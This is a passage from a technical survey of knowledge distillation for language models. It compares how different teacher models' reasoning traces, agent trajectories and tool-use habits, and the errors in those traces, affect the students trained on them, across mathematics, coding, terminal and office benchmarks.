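| Teacher | Student's loss on first reasoning tokens | Student's accuracy after training |
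|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 1.30 | 43.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.83 | 37.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 1.00 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.35 | 14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.77 | 14.5 |

The rank correlation between low loss and high accuracy in this table is only 0.09. Jin and colleagues explain that most reasoning models begin by restating the problem, while the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 models start solving it at once. The loss on the first tokens therefore doesn't measure the same thing for every teacher.

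They add that choosing reasoning by low loss would discard a teacher's most valuable steps, the ones the student was unlikely to produce itself. Generation-time selection compares continuations from a single teacher, which share a style and a level of skill, so its success need not contradict this. Between teachers, a low loss can reflect habits similar to the student's, simpler reasoning or just a different way of opening.

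Six teachers and one student are little evidence for a general rule, and the ranking is odd because Phi-4, the worst teacher in the 55-pair comparison, comes second here. Luo and colleagues found that training on as many as 8,000 long traces can leave a student worse than it was before, and this dataset has only 1,000. The paraphrase test may therefore be predicting which teacher harms the student least in a short training run.

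### Editing the text, in code and tool use

All these measures could be reflecting something other than fit, such as length or format. A stronger test of whether fit matters is to edit the text and see whether the student changes. The best examples of this test come from outside mathematics, where the measures themselves have had little testing. The rank-surprisal ratio, for instance, was introduced without tests on traces about code or commonsense questions, and without a theory of why it works.

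Huang, Yang and colleagues (*How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, 2026) used two models to write training data for competitive programming. In their method, TESSY, the teacher (GPT-OSS-120B) writes the substance of each solution and the student (Qwen3-8B) writes the connecting phrases. For example, the student might open with "Okay, let's see", the teacher supplies the recurrence that solves the problem, and the student adds "Alternatively, here's an idea" before the teacher continues.

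The teacher and the student take turns writing up to 20 tokens at a time. After each turn, a small classifier finds the point where the text switches between style and substance and deletes everything after it. The other model continues from there. The student writes the final answer alone. Teacher tokens make up to 78% of the result.

The researchers trained the student on 80,000 examples of each kind of data. The table shows its scores on four programming benchmarks.

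| Training data | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | LiveCodeBench Pro | OJBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.1 | 49.6 | 25.4 | 18.8 |
| Best of five student responses | 54.6 | 48.0 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's answer | 35.3 | 33.1 | 21.4 | 14.0 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's answer | 47.9 | 43.4 | 24.4 | 12.5 |
| Teacher only | 41.3 | 36.6 | 22.1 | 8.7 |
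| TESSY | 62.9 | 55.4 | 36.7 | 25.4 |

The teacher's own text lowered the student's score on every benchmark, the mixed text raised it on every one, and the student's own responses changed almost nothing. In the third row, the teacher wrote only the final answers, but the student's score on LiveCodeBench v5 still fell by 20 points. Huang and colleagues say that more teacher text generally did more harm, but this row suggests that where the mismatch occurs can matter more than how much there is.

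The gain over teacher-only data was 1.1 points with Qwen3-235B (a teacher from the student's own family), 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 16.8 with GPT-OSS-120B. If style is the problem, the gain should be larger with a less similar teacher. The harm from teacher-only data also depends on how well the student could already reason. Teacher-only data improved the base version of Qwen3-8B, which hasn't had the later training in reasoning. Both versions of the base student still ended well below the regular Qwen3-8B with no further training.

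However, TESSY changes more than style. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the mixed text scored 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher alone, which caught up only when it had 64,000 tokens. The student's phrases seem to have shortened the reasoning. The trained students were tested under the same 40,000-token limit, so some of their improvement may come from finishing their answers within it.

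A smaller edit in *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) is less open to such doubts. The researchers trained student coding agents on several teachers' successful records of the same tasks, which involved finding the part of a program that caused a fault. Records from Qwen3-235B and Claude improved the students on SWE-bench, while records from o3-mini made them worse. o3-mini often put its reasoning in one turn and its tool call in the next, so the students learned to write turns with only reasoning and stopped calling tools. When the researchers joined each piece of reasoning to the action that followed it, without changing the content of either, the same records improved the students.

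## Teachers for terminal, coding and tool-using agents

A student learns from an agent's trajectories which files to open, when to act and when to stop. Two teachers can complete the same task and differ in all of these, so equally successful trajectories can teach different habits. In *Hybrid-Gym*, the way o3-mini split its turns was enough to make its trajectories bad training data. Larger comparisons suggest that such habits explain much of why a strong agent can be a poor teacher.

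### Four teachers and 8,100 shared tasks

Yang and colleagues built Terminal-Lego, a collection of terminal tasks, to compare teachers under equal conditions. They started from StackOverflow questions that had an accepted answer. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each question into a task in the format of Terminal-Bench. A program then ran the reference solutions and kept the 15,389 of 36,846 tasks whose solutions passed.

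The earlier comparison of Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2 used 8,100 of these tasks, which all four teachers had solved through Terminus-2. The table adds the other two teachers and a smaller student, and shows scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Before training, the two Qwen3 students scored 2.5% and 3.4%.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per task | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
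| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The strongest agent produced the weakest students, and the weakest agent produced the strongest. The paper gives no margins of error for these results, but another of its experiments shows how much scores can vary between samples of the same data. The researchers drew three random samples of 15,000 trajectories from an existing dataset, Nemotron-Terminal, which also used DeepSeek-V3.2 as its teacher. The 32-billion-parameter students trained on them scored 19.9%, 17.2% and 17.9%, a spread of 2.7 points, though only the sample differed. DeepSeek's 5.1-point lead over Claude is therefore probably real, especially since DeepSeek leads at both student sizes. Its 1.1-point lead over GLM-5 is smaller than that spread and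 amounts to one task out of 89.

The choice of tasks mattered about as much as the choice of teacher. The larger student scored 24.3% when trained on 15,300 of DeepSeek's Terminal-Lego trajectories, six percentage points above the average for the Nemotron samples.

Keeping only the tasks that all the teachers solved hides a strong teacher's ability to solve harder ones. The same objection applies to Li and colleagues' mathematics experiment. The filter hid little in Terminal-Lego because the tasks were easy, with Claude passing 88.7% of the full collection and DeepSeek about 83%. On Terminal-Bench, Claude scores 30 points higher than DeepSeek. Claude would supply far more successful trajectories on tasks that hard, and this experiment can't show whether the larger supply would outweigh the drawbacks of its habits.

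Claude had also designed the environments, so as a teacher it could perhaps guess their contents without looking, which would shorten its trajectories. Repeating the comparison on tasks by a different author would show how much this matters.

### Inspect, act, verify

Yang and colleagues attribute the result to what each teacher's trajectories show. DeepSeek tends to list folders, read files, run part of a command and check the outcome before it continues. Claude tends to make a short series of edits. It averages 3.8 turns, including the second declaration of completion that Terminus-2 requires, which leaves fewer than three for the work itself. A student that copies only the edits learns what to type for one particular set of files, but copying the inspection teaches it how to find out what a new environment contains. The researchers call this training signal from inspection "environment-grounded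 supervision".

To measure it, they sorted commands into actions, which change or run something, and observations, which only display something. Their targeted observation ratio (TOR) is the share of actions that follow an observation of the same file or a closely related path:

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{|\{a \in \mathcal{A} : \exists\, o \in \mathcal{O},\ o \prec a \ \text{and}\ \text{align}(o,a)\}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

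Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions in a trajectory, $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations, $o \prec a$ means that $o$ came before $a$, and $\text{align}(o,a)$ means that their paths match or one contains the other.

Suppose an agent has to repair a backup script. After reading `scripts/backup.sh`, it takes four actions: it rewrites the file, runs it, creates the folder `/srv/archive` and installs a package. The agent had already read the file involved in two of those actions, rewriting and running the script, so the ratio is 50%. If it had read the script only after rewriting and running it, the ratio would be zero.

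The second agent shows a weakness of the measure, which counts observations made before an action but mostly leaves out checks made afterwards, although checking is part of the proposed explanation. In DeepSeek's trajectories, 48% of the turns that mix observation and action commands have observations only after the action, and 30% have them only before it.

The teachers' ratios were 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek, the same order as the larger student's scores. With four teachers, the two orders would match by chance once in 24 times, so the agreement is only suggestive. Experiments that change the trajectories but keep the same teacher are more informative.

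### Changing the habit and keeping the teacher

The next table collects these experiments. Each row is a different training set, and the scores are again from Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Trajectories | Number | TOR | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, successful | 8,100 | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |
| Same, observation turns masked | 8,100 | 5.3% | 3.8% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek, hard tasks, high ratio | 1,100 | 14.3% | 7.5% | 14.6% |
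| DeepSeek, hard tasks, random choice | 1,100 | 13.5% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek, hard tasks, low ratio | 1,100 | 11.1% | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek, failed | 2,500 | 14.1% | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| Claude, usual prompt | 8,100 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| Claude, told to inspect first | 8,100 | 6.6% | – | 19.5% |

For the masking test, the researchers kept DeepSeek's trajectories intact but removed the loss on turns that contained only observations. The student could still read those commands and their output, but it was no longer trained to write the commands. The larger student lost almost seven points and fell below Claude's student, so evidently students need to be trained to write inspection commands as well as shown the results.

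However, the mask removed about 40% of the teacher's turns from training, and removing that many might do harm regardless of which turns they were. In a finer test, the researchers masked the same number of turns in each condition. The larger student scored 19.7% when they masked observations with no related action and 19.1% when they masked observation turns at random. When they masked half of the targeted observations, it scored either 17.2% or 17.6%; the paper gives both numbers. This order fits the explanation, but the difference of about two points is smaller than the spread between the random Nemotron samples.

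The comparison of high and low ratios is similarly weak. DeepSeek attempted 1,100 hard tasks five times each, and the researchers picked one successful attempt per task by its ratio. The larger student scored 2.8 points higher when trained on the high-ratio attempts. For another test, the researchers picked the shortest and the longest successful attempts from the same pool, and both sets had higher ratios (15.5% and 14.8%) than the supposedly high-ratio set. That should be impossible if the high-ratio set held the highest-ratio attempt for every task.

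More surprisingly, the larger student learned slightly more from 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed trajectories than from 8,100 of Claude's successful ones, though the difference is less than one task. The smaller student scored only a point higher than before training. Failures are more common on harder tasks, so the dataset of failures differed in its tasks as well as its outcomes. Still, a capable student can clearly learn something useful from failed trajectories.

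The best evidence comes from a change to Claude's instructions that fixed most of the problem with its usual trajectories, which were poor training data. The researchers added two sentences to the prompt, telling Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly and to start editing only after checking the current files. When Claude repeated the same 8,100 tasks, its ratio rose to 6.6%, and the larger student's score rose by about four points, closing roughly four-fifths of the gap with DeepSeek's student. Claude's own pass rate on the whole collection also rose, from 88.7% to 95.4%. The teacher and the tasks stayed the same, so the student's gain came from the change in Claude's behavior.

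DeepSeek's trajectories produced the best student even though they were the hardest to imitate, which conflicts with the simple idea that students learn best from teachers they can imitate easily. At the end of training, the larger student's loss was 0.183 on DeepSeek's trajectories and between 0.063 and 0.070 on those from the other teachers. Yang and colleagues suggest that the high loss reflects a way of working that the student lacked. It could also mean that DeepSeek's text was more varied. The loss is averaged over whole trajectories, so it doesn't show which tokens stayed difficult and can't distinguish the two explanations.

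### Five teachers for a coding agent

Raoof and colleagues compared GPT-5.3-Codex with four open models and also found that the strongest agent was the worst teacher. They trained an 8-billion-parameter student on 10,000 trajectories from each model, using the same mix of tasks for all five. They tested on SWE-bench Verified-100, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and TBLite, a set of 100 terminal tasks at four levels of difficulty.

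| Teacher | SWE-bench | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 18.6% |
| GLM-5 | 33.0% | 14.3% | 7.5% | 18.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 28.0% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 26.0% | 17.0% | 6.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | 10.4% | 3.8% | 11.9% |

GPT-5.3-Codex's student came last on all three benchmarks. The standard errors are between one and two points, so its deficit is well beyond noise in the tests. The researchers describe filtering trajectories by length, timeouts and helper agents, but not by success, so GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest agent, presumably supplied the largest share of correct work even though its student scored lowest. That student still far outscored the untrained model, which averaged 2.7%.

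Among the four open models, however, the two newest produced students that scored about five points higher on SWE-bench than GLM-4.7's. Within the GLM family, where differences in style should be smaller, the student's score rose with each version, from 26% to 28% to 33%. Among otherwise similar models, a better coding agent does seem to be a better coding teacher. But on TBLite, GLM-4.7 and GLM-4.6 were better teachers than the two newer models, and on Terminal-Bench the four are too close to rank.

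Raoof and colleagues name GLM-4.7 as the best teacher because they rescaled each benchmark before averaging, which gives more weight to the smaller differences on the terminal tests. The top three teachers are level in the unscaled averages. GLM-4.7 also had an advantage because the researchers chose the task mix by training students on its trajectories, and a mix chosen with Kimi K2.5 might have favored that model.

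### Why a minimum length can help when longer runs don't

The same study found that discarding trajectories with fewer than five turns improved the student. The student averaged 19.9% over the three benchmarks, compared with 18.4% when the researchers removed runs that had timed out and 17.1% when they removed the records of helper agents.

Longer trajectories also contain more text, so the researchers repeated the test with about 145 million tokens in each dataset. The student trained on 9,859 trajectories of five turns or more averaged 18.0%, and the one trained on 14,470 randomly chosen trajectories averaged 14.5%. The gain was 5.4 points on SWE-bench and 3.8 on Terminal-Bench. The random sample may be an unusually weak baseline, though, because in the comparison of teachers, a student trained on 10,000 of GLM-4.7's trajectories without the five-turn minimum averaged 18.2%.

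Yang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. For each of their 1,100 hard tasks, they compared DeepSeek's shortest successful attempt with its longest. The larger student scored 13.9% when trained on the short attempts and 12.7% when trained on the long ones. The smaller student also did slightly better with the short ones.

These results concern different lengths. DeepSeek's shortest attempts averaged 8.9 turns, so most would probably have passed a five-turn filter. Its longest averaged 12.2 turns, and about one of the three extra turns contained an error. A five-turn cutoff removes runs that have little room for inspection, such as Claude's, which averaged 3.8 turns. Going from nine turns to twelve adds errors and repairs without raising the share of actions with a targeted observation.

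The cutoff also changes which tasks remain, because short runs tend to come from easy tasks. Some short runs may also be attempts in which the agent gave up early. Yang and colleagues kept the tasks the same, so their comparison better isolates the effect of length.

The number of turns alone doesn't explain the ranking of teachers either. Yang and colleagues selected 1,700 tasks on which no teacher's terminal output contained an error message. When trained on these trajectories, DeepSeek's larger student scored 19.1%, GLM-5's 15.4%, Qwen3.5-Plus's 11.2% and Claude's 10.5%. Qwen3.5-Plus had used more turns than GLM-5 (4.9 against 4.1), but its student did worse. Error recovery can't be the main cause of DeepSeek's lead in this test, since the trajectories contained no visible errors.

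### Hidden reasoning as a rival explanation

The worst teacher in each study was a proprietary model (Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex). Developers of such models often return only the final text or a summary of the reasoning. A model that reasons at length before it writes can work out what a file must contain in its hidden reasoning, then edit the file correctly on the first attempt. The student sees the edit but not the reasoning, so it would learn to act abruptly, and how often the teacher inspects files would have little to do with it.

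OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) gives this explanation some support. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, summarizes its comparison of students trained on coding and defensive security work. After supervised fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning, students given exact reasoning did better than those given high-level summaries. O'Shei gives no scores, so the size of the effect can't be compared with the gaps between teachers.

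Missing reasoning could explain part of Claude's and GPT-5.3-Codex's poor results, but not all of Claude's. The instruction to inspect first closed most of the gap between Claude's student and DeepSeek's, even though it revealed no hidden reasoning. Every Terminus-2 turn also includes a written analysis and plan, which supply some of the reasoning, though perhaps in polished form. In *Hybrid-Gym*, Claude's records improved students on SWE-bench, so a proprietary model is not necessarily a bad teacher.

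No one has directly tested either explanation for GPT-5.3-Codex. Raoof and colleagues did not measure how often each teacher inspected files or rerun GPT-5.3-Codex with different instructions. An informative experiment would train one student on the full trajectories of an open teacher with visible reasoning, and another on the same trajectories with the reasoning replaced by summaries. Researchers could then compare the loss in performance with the gaps in these two studies.

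### Many light calls or a few heavy ones

Tool habits are easier to isolate in mathematics with a code interpreter, because two teachers can have nearly equal scores and use the tool very differently. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used student models that were already good at written reasoning but rarely called the interpreter when they had it. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 0.07 calls per problem, and its accuracy fell from 54.3% without the tool to 50.3% with it.

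The two candidate teachers, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7, both scored 99.2% on AIME 2025 and were within about one point of each other on two other competition benchmarks. GPT-OSS-120B used the interpreter on 99.7% of problems and wrote snippets averaging 137 tokens, while MiniMax-M2.7 used it on 66.4% and wrote programs averaging 325 tokens.

Suppose the problem is to count the ways dominoes can tile a board 3 squares high and 20 wide. A teacher that makes light calls might write a short function to count the tilings for widths 2, 4 and 6, which gives 3, 11 and 41. It might then use another short call to check that each number is four times the previous one minus the one before that, and extend the pattern to width 20. The interpreter keeps earlier variables and functions, so the teacher doesn't have to write them again. A teacher that makes heavy calls would plan the whole calculation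 in words and then write one long program. If the program failed, the teacher would rewrite most of it.

Cheng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter student on 16,000 trajectories from each teacher. On BeyondAIME, GPT-OSS-120B's student was more accurate than MiniMax-M2.7's. It made 29.3 calls per problem and wrote 37,200 tokens, compared with 1.2 calls and 68,300 tokens. The researchers argue that short snippets are easier for a small model to write correctly and feed results back into its reasoning sooner, and that reusing earlier code saves effort.

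Those reasons are plausible, but MiniMax-M2.7's student averaged 68,300 tokens per response and the researchers' usual limit was 80,000, so many of its answers were probably cut off. The experiment also has only two teachers and one student, so snippet size, frequency of use and general writing style all changed together.

The ranking still contrasts with the results from the 55 teacher-student pairs in written mathematics, where GPT-OSS-120B, with its short traces, was among the worst teachers. Here it was the better choice because it tended to use a tool for small calculations. A model's value as a teacher can therefore vary greatly with the skill the student is meant to learn.

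Training on tool use can also make a student worse at solving problems without the tool. When the student trained only on trajectories with tool use, its accuracy on BeyondAIME *without* the tool fell from 54.3% to 34.1%, and 44% of its answers hit the length limit. It wrote programs in its reasoning, made up their output, and kept revising based on those results. Adding written solutions without tools to the training data raised the score to 49.0%. With the tool available, the student trained on this mixture did about as well on BeyondAIME as the one trained only on tool use, and slightly better on HMMT 2025, another competition.

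The choice of questions also mattered. Cheng and colleagues had the teacher solve each problem several times with and without the interpreter, and kept the problems on which it did much better with the interpreter. Training on these problems gave the student 75.0% on HMMT 2025, compared with 69.6% for a random selection. At a later stage, dropping trajectories longer than 16,000 tokens raised the score from 78.3% to 82.5%, which agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that longer successful runs are not better.

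After further training with reinforcement learning, a 30-billion-parameter student matched GPT-OSS-120B's scores on AIME 2025 (99.2%) and HMMT 2025 (92.5%) and scored higher on IMOAnswerBench (80.3% to 77.3%). The teacher's lasting contribution may have been less the mathematics than the habit of using the tool, which the students lacked before training.

### Single function calls

Much everyday tool use is simpler than this. A model receives descriptions of some functions, such as `get_forecast(city, day)`, and answers a request by writing `get_forecast("Oslo", "Friday")`. The hard part is choosing the right function and filling in its arguments, with little or nothing to inspect first. Compared with terminal work, how the teacher investigates should matter less, and how accurately it handles names and formats should matter more.

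Raoof and colleagues did not compare teachers on function calls, but they tested their finished models on a version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which they had not used to select data. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 of GLM-4.7's coding and terminal trajectories raised its score from 34.4% to 79.4%, even though those tasks were much longer than the ones in the test. Increasing the training set to 100,000 trajectories from the same teacher lowered that score to 65.9% but raised the score on the full SWE-bench Verified set from 22.7% to 38.9%.

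At 32 billion parameters, their model scored 85.9%. A model trained on the Nemotron-Terminal dataset, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher, scored 69.1%, barely above the untrained model's 68.3%. The two datasets used different tasks as well as different teachers, and either could explain the gap. This may therefore not be another case of teacher rankings depending on the skill, even though DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best teacher in the Terminal-Lego comparison.

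### A stronger teacher for office work

In the most recent comparison, the stronger teacher produced the better student by a wide margin. In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) created 112,686 tasks from 612 occupations. In one task, the agent has to compare the costs of four suppliers of shipping cartons over three years, build a spreadsheet and recommend a supplier. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each supplied trajectories for the same 30,000 tasks. The student was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion for each token.

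The test was GDPval, a set of 220 professional tasks. A judging model compares two submissions for the same task, and the results are converted into Elo ratings. The table gives average counts per task, measured on the training tasks for the teachers and on GDPval for the students.

| | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's rating | 1646 | 1427 |
| Student's rating | 1483 | 1248 |
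| Teacher's turns | 60.7 | 38.0 |
| Student's turns | 99.8 | 53.8 |
| Teacher's tool calls | 65.8 | 44.9 |
| Student's tool calls | 110.4 | 66.0 |
| Teacher's reasoning tokens | 48,127 | 48,368 |
| Student's reasoning tokens | 79,076 | 61,723 |

The student's rating was 879 before training, so both teachers improved it greatly. A lead of 235 points means that GLM-5.3's student would win about 80% of direct comparisons with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The teachers themselves were 219 points apart, and each student ended 160 to 180 points below its own teacher. In this case the stronger teacher's advantage carried over to its student almost unchanged, but two teachers are too few to establish a general rule.

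This is probably because office tasks have no simple test of success. Terminal-Lego's filter kept only work that passed the same tests, which removed much of the difference in quality between Claude and DeepSeek-V3.2. Zeng and colleagues mainly removed runs that were repetitive or had missing or very thin results. Mediocre spreadsheets could stay in the dataset, so the better teacher's examples were of higher quality.

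The teacher's behavior may matter as much as its strength. In WorkFactory, GLM-5.3 used 60% more turns than DeepSeek-V4-Flash with almost the same amount of reasoning, and its student also used far more turns than the other student. GLM-5.3 was thus both the stronger teacher and the one that interacted most with its environment, whereas the stronger teacher in Terminal-Lego interacted least. The WorkFactory result therefore can't separate the effect of teacher strength from that of visible interaction. It does count against hidden reasoning as a general explanation for differences between teachers, because the two students learned from similar amounts of reasoning text.

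The conditions were not perfectly equal. For the longest 5% of GLM-5.3's runs, Zeng and colleagues kept a trajectory only if a judge preferred its result to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash had built the tasks and tested whether an agent could complete them, so the tasks should have suited it as a teacher. Neither difference seems large enough to explain 235 points.

A student can copy the length of its teacher's interactions before it learns to use the extra turns well. On GDPval, the untrained model averaged 25 turns per task. After training on 2,000 of GLM-5.3's tasks, it averaged 163, and 21.9% of its runs hit the limit of 250 turns. With 110,000 tasks, the average fell to 86 and the share at the limit to 2.7%, while the student's rating kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar sequence in mathematics. Tool calls rose sharply early in training while accuracy fell, and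 accuracy recovered only once the calls began to produce useful intermediate results.

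## Errors and traits that pass from teacher to student

A student trained on its teacher's text learns the mistakes along with the useful steps. A solution to the pencil problem can end in a wrong number, or reach the right answer, 33, through faulty steps. A sound solution can also contain a habit unrelated to correctness, such as praising the question before answering it.

Checking the teacher's examples against an answer key removes only those with wrong answers. Having a model judge each step may also remove some with faulty reasoning, though the judge makes errors too. Neither check screens for the teacher's habits, so someone has to notice a habit and then write a filter for it.

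*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of faulty reasoning that checking the final answer would not catch. The task is to count the possible four-course programs drawn from English, algebra, geometry, history, art and Latin that include English and at least one mathematics course. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model first counted the 3 programs that contain both mathematics courses. It then counted these same programs twice more, once as "English, Algebra, and another math course" and once as the equivalent with geometry. Its total of 9 is correct only because the 6 it added by mistake equal the 6 programs it left out, which contain only one mathematics course.

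The researchers found fundamental flaws in four of ten solutions with right answers from this model, and in two of ten from a Qwen model. Of ten solutions with wrong answers from each, six from this model and seven from the Qwen model had only minor problems. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that filtering by answer key discards a good deal of sound reasoning and keeps some unsound reasoning.

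### What gets past a check

Suppose a teacher attempts 10,000 problems once each, and the verifier passes 98% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| | Teacher right 80% of the time | Teacher right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Right answers that pass | 7,840 | 3,920 |
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong answers that pass | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong share of the dataset | 1.3% | 7.1% |

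The same verifier leaves more than five times the share of errors in the weaker teacher's dataset. In general, if the teacher is right with probability $p$, the wrong share is

$$\frac{0.05\,(1-p)}{0.98\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

The formula also works for a single problem, with $p$ as the teacher's chance of solving it. When $p$ is 95%, 0.3% of accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to 31% when $p$ is 10%, and to 83% when $p$ is 1%.

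Errors therefore concentrate on hard problems. Suppose the stronger teacher's average of 80% comes from solving 8,000 easy problems 95% of the time and 2,000 hard ones 20% of the time. Then 80 of the 100 wrong examples are answers to hard problems, and they make up 17% of the accepted answers to those problems. Repeated sampling until every problem has one accepted answer would raise the hard problems' share of the dataset from 6% to 20%, and the overall share of wrong answers from 1.3% to 3.6%.

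Real verifiers accept wrong answers more readily on some problems than on others, which is one reason filtered data from low-compute generators can contain so many false positives. A mistake in the answer key does even more harm, because the verifier then rejects right answers and accepts wrong ones that match the key.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested what damage to a teacher's text a student could tolerate. They altered 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview in different ways and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version. For one dataset, they instead used 4,618 traces that ended in wrong answers. The table shows the student's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

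| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Two-thirds of the steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

The student learned a great deal from traces with wrong answers or altered numbers. It learned almost nothing from shuffled steps, and training on steps from other problems made it much worse than before. Students trained on shuffled steps began more than 92% of their responses with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before they had written anything to reconsider.

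Wrong answers in the training data reduced the student's gain by a third, or 3.2 points. Three problems on AIME 2024 account for 2.5 of those points, so the true loss could be close to zero. Disordered steps cause much larger losses, which appear on every benchmark.

The sudden collapse when all digits are random has a plausible statistical explanation. If a program replaces each digit with probability 70%, drawing the new one from 0 to 9, the original digit still appears 37% of the time and every other digit 7% of the time. The right digit is still the most probable, and a student that learns these frequencies can recover it. When the program replaces every digit, all ten are equally likely, so the student can't recover the right one from their frequencies.

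A teacher's own mistakes may be harder for a student to ignore, because the teacher can repeat them. If a teacher always treats two successive discounts of 10% as a discount of 20%, the wrong step is the most common one in the training data, and the student learns it as a rule. The student in this study was also large and solved 85% of the MATH sample before training, so it needed to learn a way of working more than it needed to learn arithmetic.

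### Tests that found more harm

Chandra and colleagues tested a smaller and weaker student, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained it on a mix of correct solutions and deliberately flawed ones containing invented formulas and false lemmas, all written by the 27-billion-parameter version. The student's accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell steadily as the share of flawed solutions rose.

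| Training solutions | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% |
| Gemma, right answers | 23% |
| Gemma, ordinary wrong answers | 19% |
| Gemma, 25% deliberately flawed | 18% |
| Gemma, 50% deliberately flawed | 14% |
| Gemma, 75% deliberately flawed | 12% |
| Gemma, all deliberately flawed | 8% |

When a quarter of the solutions were thoroughly bad, most of the advantage over human-written solutions disappeared. Ordinary wrong solutions did much less harm than deliberately flawed ones, which fits the finding that ordinary wrong solutions often contain sound steps. The reported accuracies are all somewhat inflated because each is the highest reached during a training run.

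How much training on wrong answers harms a student also depends on the task. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, three students scored 34–38% after training on right answers and 16–21% after training on wrong ones. Almost any mistake in Countdown misses the target, so a student can learn less from a nearly correct attempt. On GSM8K, students trained on wrong answers did slightly better than those trained on right ones, but each dataset had only 594 examples.

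The largest set of tests also has the least favorable results for fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) sorted the mistakes of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model into six types, such as using the wrong operation or leaving out a step. They then used a program to insert one mistake into a correct GSM8K solution and recalculate everything after it. In the pencil problem, changing the subtraction to an addition would turn 48 − 15 = 33 into 48 + 15 = 63, making 63 the final answer.

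The researchers made 361 training sets, one undamaged and the rest varying in the type of mistake, its position and the share of damaged examples. They counted a test problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. The student solved 43.6% of the problems after training on undamaged solutions and an average of 13.8% when every solution was damaged. A mistake in the first equation did more harm than one in the last.

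They also tested errors in the steps separately from errors in the final answer. Correct steps with a wrong answer did the most harm, followed by wrong steps with a wrong answer, then wrong steps with the right answer. This ranking is partly a product of the test, which grades only the final answer, so learning to write wrong answers directly lowers a student's score. Still, the ranking is mildly reassuring, because checking training examples against an answer key doesn't catch wrong steps that end in the right answer.

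Several differences could explain why this student was harmed so much more than the one in Li, Cao and colleagues' study. It was far smaller, its solutions were only a few lines long, and each mistake carried through to the end of the program. A long trace from a strong model may contain one bad step among dozens of good ones, and a later step sometimes corrects it.

Reinforcement learning with correct answers as the reward also reversed the damage. Afterward, the average student solved about 60% of the problems, no matter how much of its earlier training data had been damaged. A student fine-tuned on just eight three-line examples of wrong addition reached a final score of 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after fine-tuning on all the correct solutions and 35.0% with no fine-tuning. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning teaches the form of a solution and reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning.

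That conclusion fits these results, but there are reasons for caution. Eight examples of correct addition led to only 60.9%, and there is no obvious reason why wrong sums should produce a score eight points higher than correct ones. Results may simply vary by several points between runs. The experiment also tested only one small model on grade-school problems.

### Whether removing wrong answers helps

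A filter that removes wrong answers also changes which problems remain. To compare filters on datasets of equal size, Guha and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers for each filter, applied the filter and trained a student on 31,600 of those left. In mathematics, students averaged 64.8% when trained on a random half of the answers and 61.4% when trained on answers that a GPT model had verified. Guha and colleagues therefore left verification out of their final dataset.

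Dataset size can't explain that loss. The most likely cause is that errors are more common on hard problems, so filtering out errors also removes many of the problems a student could learn the most from. The judging model may also have rejected correct answers that were long or unusual.

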